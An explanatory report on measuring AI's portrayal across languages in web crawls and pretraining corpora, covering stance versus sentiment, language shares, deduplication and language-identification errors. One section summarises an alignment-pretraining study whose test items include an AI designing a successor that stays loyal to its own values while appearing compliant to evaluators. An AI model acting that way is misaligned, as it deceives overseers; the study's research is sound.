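# Measuring how AI is portrayed in non-English web text and multilingual training corpora

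## What is measured, and why the language matters

Developers first train a large language model on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Most open corpora come from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages in many languages. Some of these pages are about artificial intelligence, including product announcements, newspaper columns, government strategies, film reviews, and forum threads about robots that turn on their makers. So before anyone trains the model to act as an assistant, its training text already contains a good deal about what AI systems are like and how they behave.

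Measuring how text portrays AI, whether in English, Turkish or Vietnamese, requires a few definitions. An AI-related document is one in which AI is a main subject. A chatbot review qualifies, but a phone review that lists an "AI camera" among twelve other features does not, because it only mentions AI. A document's portrayal of AI covers its stance toward AI, the topics it links to AI (such as jobs, war, medicine and cheating in exams) and the behaviour it attributes to AI systems. Stance is a text's position toward a named target, here AI, and can be favourable, unfavourable or neither. Sentiment is the positive or negative tone of the text as a whole, whatever its target.

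### Stance and sentiment come apart

Until fairly recently researchers treated stance detection and sentiment analysis as the same thing, as *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, points out. For text about AI this would be a bad mistake. Consider three invented snippets:

- *A cheerful article.* "The whole office went out dancing on Friday. After three weeks the engineers had finally shut down the AI that was emptying customers' accounts, and good riddance." The sentiment is positive and the stance is unfavourable.
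- *A sad obituary.* "She died on Tuesday, and her students still cannot believe it. The translation software she pioneered let thousands of patients talk to their doctors." The sentiment is negative and the stance is favourable.
- *A neutral report.* "The committee heard four witnesses on Monday. One of them, a retired engineer, said that AI 'will ruin us all'. Members vote in May." The sentiment is roughly neutral and the writer takes no stance, though the engineer plainly does.

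Someone who reads sentiment scores as stance gets the first two backwards, and may also get the third wrong if the four alarming words in quotation marks lower its score. The same problem arises in political text. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) distinguishes sentiment from stance with the example of a message grieving civilian deaths, which is negative in tone whichever side its author supports.

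The snippets also show that stance is harder to pin down than its one-line definition suggests. The cheerful article could oppose AI in general or only the one program that was robbing people. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey, says researchers must define the target in advance, and "AI" is a loose target because a writer can welcome it in hospitals and want it out of weapons. The survey defines stance as how an individual would answer a proposition, so it helps to phrase the target as one. The same text can get different answers for "AI does more good than harm" and "governments should slow AI down."

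The target need not appear in the text. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) gives the example of a tweet predicting that Mitt Romney would make a terrible president. If the target is Barack Obama, the tweet is probably favourable, though it never names him. Similarly, an essay about how badly humans drive can favour self-driving cars.

Sentiment analysis can be targeted at AI, so that it scores only the feeling expressed toward AI. This handles the obituary, but it does less well with text that takes a position without expressing feeling, such as "AI systems should need a licence, as medicines do". *Stance Detection* makes the general point that a response to a proposition need not contain any sentiment. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) adds that a stance target can be an event, whereas targeted sentiment usually concerns an entity or some aspect of one.

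The neutral report raises the separate problem of whose stance to record. The reporter's would be the relevant one in a study of journalism, but in a study of training text there is reason to record the engineer's too, because the model learns to predict quoted words just as it learns to predict the rest. Recording the two in separate fields takes little extra work and avoids having to choose.

### A reason to measure: the alignment pretraining experiment

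One reason to measure how training text portrays AI is that a model might pick up expectations about AI behaviour from it, then act them out when a developer asks it to play an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment, following an essay by Alex Turner. (A misaligned system acts against what its developers and users intend.) They tested the idea by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI.

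Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each went through 500 billion tokens of general web text and then a shorter stage, midtraining, of 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material. There were four data conditions:

- *Unfiltered:* the web text as it stood, with its natural amount of discussion about AI.
- *Filtered:* the same text after a keyword blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, with other documents filling the gap.
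- *Misalignment text added:* the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes the misaligned option.
- *Alignment text added:* the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of synthetic documents in which the AI takes the aligned option.

The synthetic documents imitated research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters and science fiction. To test the models, the researchers used another language model to help write 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or stay loyal to the model's own values while appearing to evaluators to follow the specification. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents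 depicted similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching synthetic documents, so the researchers could use them to check whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the added text.

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using about 2.15 million example conversations and then roughly 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after this stage. The "after" figures come from tests with a prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

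| Data condition | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misalignment text added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Alignment text added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

The strongest result is in the bottom row, where adding aligned examples cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 45% to 9%. The drop was about as large on textbook questions that the added text never addressed, and most of the gap remained after post-training. Without the assistant prompt, the post-trained unfiltered model made misaligned choices on 34.9% of the article questions, compared with 13.2% for the model trained with alignment text. Filtering reduced misaligned choices less, from 45% to 31%.

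The evidence that negative text does harm is weaker than the paper's title might suggest. The rise from 45% to 51% did not carry over to the textbook questions, where both models scored 40%. Every question has two options and the researchers tried both orders, so a model with no preference would score about 50%, which makes 51% close to chance. The researchers also trained each model only once. Their error bars come from eight variants of the prompt and don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

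After post-training, the model that had seen extra misalignment text chose *fewer* misaligned actions than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. When they instead added the misalignment documents only in midtraining, with about a tenth as many tokens, the rate of misaligned actions on article questions rose to 67%. After post-training it was still 42%, well above the unfiltered model's 34%. So timing matters as well as quantity, and counting the documents in a corpus cannot show when a developer will use them in training.

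The experiment also bears on what to count. Its documents varied how AI systems behave, not how warmly the writer felt about AI. In a side experiment, the researchers tried something closer to plain warmth, using about 880 million tokens of public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kindly AI companion written in. The novels improved the model's choices much less than the targeted documents did. The difference may have other explanations, since the targeted documents resembled the test questions and the novels spent most of their words on plot and scenery. Still, a measurement that records only favourable and unfavourable stance would miss the feature that this experiment manipulated. A sentiment measure would do worse, because many of the alignment documents have an AI consider some deception or grab for power and then decline, and a tone classifier could easily score such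 a text as grim.

### Which languages the experiment covered

Tice and colleagues trained their models in English, which they list as a limitation. The web text came from DCLM, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, and the dataset card for the DCLM Team's *DCLM-baseline* lists English as its only language. The paper's sample questions and prompts are also in English. Post-training included other languages through Aya, a multilingual collection of instructions, but Aya supplied under 5% of the example conversations and under 3% of the preference pairs, and all four models received the same ones.

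The result therefore doesn't show whether unfavourable text about AI in Korean, for example, makes a model behave worse in Korean, in English, or in any language at all. It also doesn't show whether the English effect would appear if someone asked a model the same questions in Korean. Training on a multilingual corpus might weaken the effect or spread it across languages, and we can't tell which from four models trained on English.

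The closest evidence on whether views spread between languages concerns politics. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, asked 15 models to agree or disagree with 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They kept the six models whose answers held steady when the wording changed, and found no significant overall difference between English and the other languages, though answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more in favour of environmental protection than answers in English. Because similar answers could have been a coincidence, they also trained two models toward left or right positions, using only statements from English-language party manifestos. Opinions shifted nearly uniformly across all five languages.

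This makes it plausible that what a model learns about AI from English text affects its answers in other languages as well. But Weeber and colleagues changed preferences in finished models, not during pretraining. They tested five Western European languages, all with plenty of training text, and looked only at transfer from English. They also cite a study that fits less well with their results, in which Choenni and colleagues examined twelve languages and found that cultural differences between them persisted after further training. Weeber and colleagues suspect that transfer may depend on the domain, and neither study covered AI as a domain.

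Measuring other languages is worthwhile under either hypothesis, though for different reasons. If opinions pass freely between languages, then all the text about AI works as one pool, and a language matters in proportion to how much it puts in and how far its portrayal departs from the rest. If they do not pass, a Korean speaker gets a model shaped by Korean text, and the Korean portrayal matters however small its share of the whole. Even under free transfer a small share is not automatically negligible, since synthetic documents amounting to 1% of tokens were enough to move Tice and colleagues' results by 36 percentage points. (Those documents were aimed at the test questions, and ordinary web pages are not, so this is closer to an upper bound than to an estimate.)

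### The two questions, and the steps of a measurement

The two remaining questions are which languages supply most of the AI-related text, and whether the stance of that text differs measurably from the stance of AI-related text in English. A five-point gap between Spanish and English, for example, means little if the classifier errs more often in Spanish, or if the Spanish sample is mostly news and the English one mostly product pages.

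In outline, researchers choose a corpus and a set of languages, count how much text each language has, and check that the text is in the labelled language. They search for AI-related documents in each language and estimate how many the search missed. They then draw a sample and automatically classify each document's stance toward a target fixed in advance, its topics, and the behaviour it attributes to AI systems. Qualified readers of each language label part of the sample, and researchers compare those labels with the automatic ones. They adjust for the kinds of source each language contributes and for how positive or negative those sources are about other subjects. Finally, they compare the languages and carry the uncertainty from each step through to the final figures.

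## Which languages web crawls and training corpora contain

Published figures for how much text each language supplies to a pretraining corpus vary widely. English's share is given as about 20%, 41%, 50% or 78%. Much of the variation arises because people count different units at different points between the live web and the finished corpus.

### Counting pages and counting websites

Common Crawl releases a new snapshot most months, and the one for October 2026 holds 2.16 billion pages. Since August 2018 it has used Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2) to identify the languages of its HTML pages. According to Common Crawl, CLD2 can recognise 160 languages and return up to three for one page. The official language shares use only the primary language, the one CLD2 lists first, so a Korean page with an English sidebar counts only as Korean. The shares exclude PDFs because they cover only HTML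 pages.

Common Crawl's March 2026 snapshot, CC-MAIN-2026-12, holds 1.97 billion pages. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in about thirty languages, gives the snapshot's language shares as 41.06% English, 5.98% German, 5.72% Japanese and 4.99% Simplified Chinese. At that share, about 800 million pages are in English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) lists Common Crawl shares for more languages, with English at 42.1% and Russian second at 6.5%.

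W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys the technology behind websites, put English at 49.7% of websites on 30 June 2026. It gives every site equal weight, so a one-page site counts as much as a newspaper archive with a million articles. A third estimate, from *www state of multilingualism* by OBDILCI (the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet), puts English at only 20% of web pages, with Chinese just behind. The table compares the three estimates, using Common Crawl shares from *Hyper-Datafication* and website shares for 15 August 2026 from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The last column, also from *Hyper-Datafication*, gives each language's share of the world's speakers.

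| Language | Common Crawl pages | Websites (W3Techs) | Web pages (OBDILCI) | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 49.5% | 20.1% | 18.5% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| German | 5.7% | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 1.3% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| French | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.0% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

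Estimates for Chinese vary the most. Its share of Common Crawl pages is about four times its share of websites, either because Chinese sites have more pages each or because the two samples cover different sites. OBDILCI's 19% is much harder to reconcile with the other estimates, and its own figure for the million most visited sites is only 2.8%. OBDILCI gives particular attention to sites that publish in several languages, which may explain part of its low figure for English. It says its 2026 results confirm a range of 19% to 26% for English.

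Even within a single method, English's share depends on which sites are counted. In March 2026, English was the language of 47.3% of the million most popular websites in W3Techs' ranking and 58.6% of the top thousand.

The Common Crawl column is the most relevant for a study of training text, since most open corpora start from that crawl, but Common Crawl says its data has always been biased towards English. It has asked volunteers for links in other languages from which to start its crawls. Thom Vaughan, an engineer at the organisation, reported that 67 people had helped to add over 4,700 such links. Each can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is still small compared with a snapshot of two billion pages.

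*Infini-News* (2026) indexes 1.357 billion articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive, covering August 2016 to April 2026. English accounts for 37% of them, Russian for 6.5% and German for 6.2%, all fairly close to their shares of the general crawl. Japanese accounts for only 1.3%, against 5.6% of pages in the general crawl. A study that samples languages in proportion to their share of the news archive will therefore include a much smaller share of Japanese text than one that samples the general crawl the same way.

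### From a crawled page to a training document

Developers rarely train on a raw snapshot. To build FineWeb2, for example, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025, *FineWeb2*) processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between summer 2013 and April 2024, into a corpus of about five billion documents in languages other than English. They tested the processing steps one at a time by training two otherwise identical small models, one on text that had gone through the step and one on text that had not, and comparing their scores on language benchmarks. They did this separately in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish. This procedure does nothing to preserve the crawl's original proportions of languages or subjects.

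First they removed adult sites with a blocklist and extracted the text of each remaining page with the program Trafilatura. Common Crawl's language labels describe the page before extraction, so they may not match the extracted text. For example, a page with a two-line Thai notice in an English template may look mostly English until the template is removed.

Documents that the fastText language identifier scored at least 0.65 for English were then set aside, since they belonged to an existing companion corpus, FineWeb. About 40% of documents met this threshold. That is close to CLD2's share, which is some evidence that the figure doesn't depend on the choice of language identifier.

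The other 60% went through GlotLID, an identifier with labels for 1,880 languages, which gives each document a likeliest language and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Earlier corpora discarded documents below a single cut-off for all languages, 0.7 in mC4 and 0.5 in CC-100. That penalises a language with a close relative, because the identifier is less sure of even its genuine documents. Penedo and colleagues instead set a threshold for each language from its own scores:

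threshold = max{0.3, min{0.9, median − standard deviation}}

To illustrate with invented numbers, a language with a median score of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.15 gets a threshold of 0.75. A median of 0.97 and a deviation of 0.05 would give 0.92, which the upper limit cuts to 0.9. A median of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.3 would give 0.2, which the lower limit raises to 0.3. In the experiments, Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, and Swahili with one of about 0.3. Even that low threshold discarded almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili (many of which were probably in some other language), so this step can change a small language's share by a factor of three.

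FineWeb2 removes near-duplicate documents using MinHash, which computes 14 groups of 8 hashes (short numerical fingerprints) from the five-word sequences in each document. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 hashes match in at least one group. If *s* is the proportion of five-word sequences that two documents share, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 92% when *s* is 0.8 and 5% when *s* is 0.5. The pipeline keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates.

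FineWeb2's pipeline searches for duplicates across all 96 snapshots, but only within each language. Suppose 300 Spanish-language sites copy a company's press release about an AI product. FineWeb2 will probably keep one Spanish copy, plus one each in German, Polish and Turkish if the company also issued the release in those languages. Deduplication therefore removes more text from languages whose sites copy each other heavily.

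Quality filters make the last removals, using rules about such things as repeated words or average word length. A rule tuned on English can give odd results in other languages, since words are shorter in Chinese than in English and longer in German. The cleaning step for *MADLAD 400*, a multilingual corpus from Google, treats any sentence under 20 characters as questionable and drops a document if more than 20% of its sentences are questionable. "Artificial intelligence will change the way we work." has 52 characters, so it is acceptable under this rule, but the same sentence in Chinese, 人工智能将改变我们的工作方式。, has only 15 and counts as questionable. The dataset card describes the rule as a bad heuristic for ideographic languages.

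Penedo and colleagues adapted the filtering rules to each language. They set the cut-offs for one group of filters to remove the same fraction of a language's Wikipedia as the English cut-offs remove of English Wikipedia, and those for another group to remove exactly 10% of the reference text. This should treat languages more evenly, though a language whose web pages differ greatly from its Wikipedia will still lose more text.

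A final step, which Penedo and colleagues call rehydration, adds back copies of some documents. The pipeline records how many copies each surviving document had, and they found that documents with a moderate number of copies tended to pass the quality filters most often. Those documents can appear up to ten times in training, whereas unique documents and the most heavily copied ones usually appear once. For anyone measuring portrayal, this means a corpus with one copy of each document can differ in emphasis from the text a model trains on.

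*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual language model, lists the result by language. These are the fifteen largest languages, with their shares of the documents in FineWeb2, which excludes English.

| Language | Documents (millions) | Share of FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 605 | 13.3% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 578 | 12.7% |
| German | 428 | 9.4% |
| Spanish | 406 | 8.9% |
| Japanese | 376 | 8.2% |
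| French | 333 | 7.3% |
| Italian | 219 | 4.8% |
| Portuguese | 190 | 4.2% |
| Polish | 138 | 3.0% |
| Dutch | 134 | 2.9% |
| Indonesian | 93 | 2.0% |
| Turkish | 89 | 1.9% |
| Czech | 63 | 1.4% |
| Korean | 58 | 1.3% |
| Standard Arabic | 58 | 1.3% |

Of the non-English pages in the raw Common Crawl, 11% are in Russian, about 10% each are in German, Japanese and Chinese, and about 8% each are in French and Spanish. FineWeb2's shares are within about three percentage points of these for all six languages, even though it pools eleven years of snapshots. Its pipeline therefore seems to roughly preserve the proportions among the big non-English languages.

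Coverage is worse for small languages. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but in 1,320 of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. Only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. If one document in a thousand were about AI, a language with 10,000 documents would have ten to study, so this corpus can't be used to measure how AI is portrayed in most of the world's languages.

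FineWeb2 is also limited by its end date of April 2024, less than a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT. Web text has changed since then. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the share of Common Crawl pages that contain text AI wrote entirely or edited. That share grew faster among English-only pages than among non-English-only pages, by 3 percentage points a year in one period and by 6 in the next, which ended in August 2026. Comparing English from a 2026 snapshot with Korean from a 2024 corpus would therefore mix differences between the languages with differences in how much of the text AI wrote or edited.

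### Why English has 35% of one corpus and 78% of another

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful side-by-side comparison of finished corpora. HPLT is a European academic consortium that builds open text collections, and its third release has about 30 trillion tokens. Oepen and colleagues counted the tokens in four collections with the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). The document shares and the Spanish shares in the table below are calculated from their counts.

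| Collection | English tokens | Other tokens | English share of tokens | English share of documents | Spanish share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 trillion | 13 trillion | 55% | 62% | 2.3% |
| FineWeb with FineWeb2 | 17 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 78% | 83% | 1.5% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 35% | 42% | 4.2% |
| MADLAD-400 | 1.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 38% | 42% | 5.8% |

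The FineWeb row is the outlier. FineWeb2 started from data with about 40 English documents for every 60 in other languages. Together, the finished FineWeb and FineWeb2 corpora contain 24 billion English documents and 5 billion in other languages, so the ratio of non-English to English documents fell from 1.5 to about 0.2. The two corpora may not cover exactly the same snapshots, but processing probably explains at least part of this sevenfold fall.

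Deduplication is a likely cause. FineWeb removed English duplicates only within each snapshot, whereas FineWeb2 removed duplicates across all snapshots. An English article that stays online for five years can appear in dozens of snapshots, and FineWeb may keep a copy from each, while FineWeb2 keeps only one copy of a Spanish article with the same history. Similarly, for HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues deduplicated English, Russian and Chinese only within each crawl, to save computing time, but deduplicated all other languages across all crawls.

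A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, on average, each English text survives in two copies that global deduplication would reduce to one. English in HPLT 3.0 would shrink from 16 to 8 trillion tokens and its share from 55% to 38%. With three copies the share would be 29%. In the FineWeb pair, English would fall from 78% to 63% with two copies and to 54% with three. (The HPLT figures leave Russian and Chinese as they are. Deduplicating those globally too would push English's share back up a little.)

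The change from HPLT 2.0 to HPLT 3.0 also suggests that deduplication affects the measured balance between languages. HPLT 2.0 deduplicated every language only within each crawl or collection. In HPLT 3.0, English tokens grew about fourfold, while Spanish, which was now deduplicated globally, grew by 40%. Spanish must have gained raw text as well, since HPLT 3.0 uses almost five times as much Common Crawl data, and global deduplication probably removed much of the gain. Deduplication may not explain the whole difference, however, because the new material may contain a larger share of English than the old. Deduplicating a sample from each language in the same way would test this, and is sensible before comparing amounts of text about AI in any case.

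### Tokens, documents and bytes

In all four collections, English has a larger share of documents than of tokens because non-English documents contain more tokens on average. In HPLT 3.0, they average 1,187 tokens, compared with 901 for English. The tokenizer may account for part of this difference. A tokenizer that has short codes for common English words but splits Finnish words into pieces will count more tokens for the same content in Finnish. Finnish documents in HPLT 3.0 average 1,491 tokens, but the count alone doesn't show how much of this is due to longer pages and how much to more pieces per word.

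Byte counts depend partly on the script. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for web text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter takes two, and a Chinese or Japanese character usually takes three. For languages written without spaces between words, word counts depend on the software used to split the text. In FineWeb2, Japanese ranks third by words, fourth by bytes and fifth by documents.

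A few very long documents can also skew a corpus's language shares. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus built from German academic websites, Latin makes up 0.3% of the HTML documents but 4.3% of the HTML tokens. German and English together make up 76% of the documents and 65% of the tokens.

Documents are the natural unit for measuring how often people write about AI in a language, while tokens are the natural unit for measuring how much of a model's training that text takes up. A study that counts AI-related documents needs to convert the count to tokens before reporting their share of training, ideally using the average length of those documents.

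It also needs to check which total each percentage is based on. Spanish has 658 billion tokens in HPLT 3.0, which Oepen and colleagues give as 4.86%, but their percentages for single languages are shares of the non-English part only. Dividing 658 billion by all 29 trillion tokens gives a share of 2.3%. (Multiplying 4.86% by the 45% of tokens that are not English gives 2.2% because of rounding.) Comparing the 4.86% with English's 55% would therefore overstate Spanish's share by a factor of two. The same conversion produces the last column of the table above, where Spanish ranges from 1.5% to 5.8% of the whole. Its share is largest in MADLAD-400, where it has the fewest tokens, 254 billion, because that collection has so little English.

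### Developers change the mix again before training

Developers choose which corpora to use and how heavily to sample each language, so a corpus alone doesn't determine what text a model is trained on. The datasets available to them are already weighted towards English. *Hyper-Datafication* reports that English-only datasets make up 57.4% of dataset volume on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, and that multilingual datasets that include English make up another 29.8%. Russian-only datasets make up 0.5%, and Spanish-only datasets 0.2%.

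Developers who want a more balanced model can repeat text from small languages or discard text from large ones. One standard method raises each language's size to a power below one and samples in proportion to the result. English has about 24 times as many tokens as Spanish in HPLT 3.0, but with an exponent of 0.3 the model would train on only about 2.6 times as much English as Spanish (24^0.3 ≈ 2.6). The choice of exponent can easily matter more than the choice of corpus.

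*Apertus* describes another kind of reweighting. In 20 large languages, its developers kept only the top 10% or top 33% of FineWeb2 documents by quality, so one language could end up with about three times as many documents as another that started with the same number. In all other languages, they sampled documents at random.

Korean was not among the 20 languages, though it has slightly more documents in FineWeb2 than Standard Arabic, which was. The Korean text in Apertus's training mix is therefore a random sample of Korean FineWeb2, while the Japanese text is the part that ranked highest on a quality score. If encyclopedia articles score higher than forum threads, for example, the Korean and Japanese text will portray AI differently even if Korean and Japanese writers hold identical views. Estimating how much text about AI a model was trained on in each language requires counting the AI-related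 tokens that remain after the developer's selection and multiplying them by the number of times the developer repeated them. Counts from the full corpus can't replace this when the selection keeps some kinds of document more often than others.

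## Whether the text is what its language label says

Every language share given so far depends on labels that software assigned. For German these labels are almost always right, but in HPLT 3.0's Bosnian data about seven documents in ten are in some other language. Even a correctly labeled page may be a machine translation of English text.

### How software identifies a language

Most language identifiers use character n-grams, which are short runs of letters such as "ung", common in German and rare in Spanish. CLD2, the identifier behind Common Crawl's language labels, is a naive Bayes classifier. It learns how often each n-gram occurs in each language, then picks the language in which the n-grams on a page would be most probable. If "ung" were twenty times as common in German as in Spanish, each occurrence would multiply the odds of German over Spanish by twenty. A long paragraph has hundreds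 of n-grams, so the answer is usually clear.

*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer fastText method. A fastText model learns a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and each n-gram, adds up the vectors for a text, and converts the sum into one score per language, scaled so that the scores sum to 1. GlotLID, which FineWeb2 uses, and OpenLID, which HPLT uses, are both fastText models. OpenLID covers about 200 languages, far fewer than GlotLID, and learns only from openly licensed text.

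Because the scores sum to 1, the model always gives some label on its list the highest score, even for a language it has never seen. For example, people write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, but the OpenLID version used for HPLT 3.0 had learned only the Cyrillic form, so it labelled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian. According to Fedorova and colleagues, this accounts for about half of the text that HPLT 3.0 labels Bosnian. Other labels collect junk such as program code and broken characters. Fedorova and colleagues call these "trash bin" languages, and Ligurian was one in HPLT 3.0.

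Adding the missing language helps, but closely related languages remain hard to separate. Fedorova and colleagues tested their new version, which covers Latin-script Serbian, on sentences from parliamentary debates. It correctly labelled 48% of the Bosnian sentences, and only 12% of the sentences it labelled Bosnian were Bosnian. Some of the labels counted as errors may be acceptable, since the reference labels recorded the speaker's country and many sentences are equally good Bosnian and Serbian. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) argues more generally that the text alone often can't determine a single correct label for close varieties and very short texts. A study of AI's portrayal could reasonably pool Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, or separate them by the country of the website.

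Small languages have a further problem because even a tiny error rate produces many errors on a huge crawl. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 10,000 are in a certain small language. An identifier finds 98% of those and wrongly adds one in 10,000 of the other pages. The resulting corpus has 9,800 correct pages and about 100,000 wrong ones, so only about 9% of it is in the right language. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Caswell and colleagues in which an identifier with a median score of 98% on benchmark data produced corpora with a median precision of 5%.

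### CommonLID: testing identifiers on web text

Developers have mostly tested language identifiers on clean text, such as professional translations and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a test set built from web pages. Native speakers, most of them language-technology researchers, marked which parts of a page were in their language. The test set contains 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages.

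They then ran eight identifiers on CommonLID and on five other test sets. The table compares CommonLID with FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100. Each score is an average over the languages that the system covers, with every language weighted equally.

| System | F1 on FLORES+ | F1 on CommonLID | CommonLID languages covered |
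|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 68 |
| fastText (Meta's NLLB model) | 92.2 | 72.6 | 74 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 96 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 55 |
| Franc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 70 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 86 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 23 |

All eight systems do worse on web text, and GlotLID drops by 28 points. Not all of that is due to messy web pages, because the two test sets contain different languages and the scoring can count a general label such as "Arabic" as wrong when it is compared with "Modern Standard Arabic". CLD2's lead doesn't make it the best choice overall, since it covers fewer languages than GlotLID. On 76 languages that seven of the systems share, with all the test sets pooled, GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 scored 84.7.

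Many of the errors are on short lines full of names. GlotLID labelled "Tags: Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F." as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a Spanish listing for a Peugeot pepper mill as Finnish. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), the blog post announcing the test set, shows a row of French rating categories that an identifier labelled as Maltese. Pages about AI have plenty of lines like this ("Tags: ChatGPT, OpenAI, Gemini"), so labelling whole documents is safer than labelling lines. But documents can mix languages. In HPLT 3.0, an average of only about 72% of the segments in a language's documents have the same label as the document. The rest probably include English menus and short segments that the identifier got wrong.

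For most of the smallest languages, the main text available for training language identifiers is religious, often the Bible. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that GlotLID tends to select religious text from the web as a result. The errors therefore depend on the subject of the text, which matters a great deal for measuring portrayal. A sermon resembles the training text, whereas an article about chatbots is full of borrowed English words that the Bible doesn't contain. The identifier may well find the sermon and miss the article, in which case the corpus would understate how much people write about AI in that language.

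CommonLID can't show how often this happens, because existing language identifiers preselected its pages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used three identifiers to pick candidate pages from Common Crawl, and added pages from MADLAD-400, which another identifier had labelled. A page that all of them missed could not be in the test set. They chose this method because speakers of a small language would otherwise have had to search through huge numbers of irrelevant pages. The preselection probably makes the scores too high, especially for unusual kinds of text.

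The test set is also very uneven. Uzbek has 43,189 lines, but Korean has eight, Ukrainian two and Polish one. Researchers need other evidence for the last three languages.

### What people found when they read the corpora

Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) carried out the first large manual audit in *Quality at a Glance*. Fifty-one volunteers read up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language corpora in five public collections. In 87 corpora less than half the text was usable, and in 15 none of it was. In mC4, Google's multilingual web corpus, much of the text labelled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of that labelled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana.

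These problems had gone largely unreported because they barely show up in overall averages. Across the audited languages in mC4, 16% of lines were in the wrong language when every language counts equally, but only 2.3% when languages are weighted by size. Someone who samples a multilingual corpus at random will mostly see English, Russian, Spanish and German, which were nearly perfect, and conclude that the labels are fine.

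Oepen and colleagues had native or fluent speakers read random documents from HPLT 3.0, a much newer corpus, in 23 languages, with an average of about 350 documents per language. The table shows ten of the languages, with 95% confidence intervals for the percentage of documents with each problem. Artifacts are leftovers from the web page, such as menu items and cut-off text. Unnatural text includes word lists for search engines, boilerplate and very obvious machine translation.

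| Language | Wrong language | Artifacts | Unnatural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian | 66–75% | 52–62% | 3–8% |
| Asturian | 19–31% | 2–9% | 2–8% |
| Croatian | 6–12% | 42–52% | 7–14% |
| Yoruba | 4–11% | 7–16% | 0–5% |
| Japanese | 0–1% | 47–61% | 13–23% |
| English | 0–1% | 29–43% | 0–5% |
| Spanish | 0–1% | 15–23% | 5–10% |
| Czech | 0–1% | 4–7% | 24–30% |
| German | 0–1% | 0–3% | 5–13% |
| Catalan | 0–2% | 0–3% | 0–1% |

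The first column shows that wrong-language text is too rare in large languages such as Japanese, Spanish and German to affect a comparison of how AI is portrayed in them. The data labelled Bosnian is unusable as Bosnian, and the data labelled Asturian contains a lot of Spanish.

The other two columns are harder to trust. Czech had two annotators; one marked 34% of texts as unnatural and the other 1%. The published interval of 24–30% accounts for uncertainty from sampling documents, but not from the choice of annotator. If it comes from pooling the two, the stricter annotator must have read about four-fifths of the documents, and swapping their workloads would have given a figure near 8%. The difference in artifacts between Japanese and German may also be partly due to different annotators. Artifacts still matter in a study of AI, because a leftover menu link to a site's "AI" section can make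 a page about football appear to mention AI.

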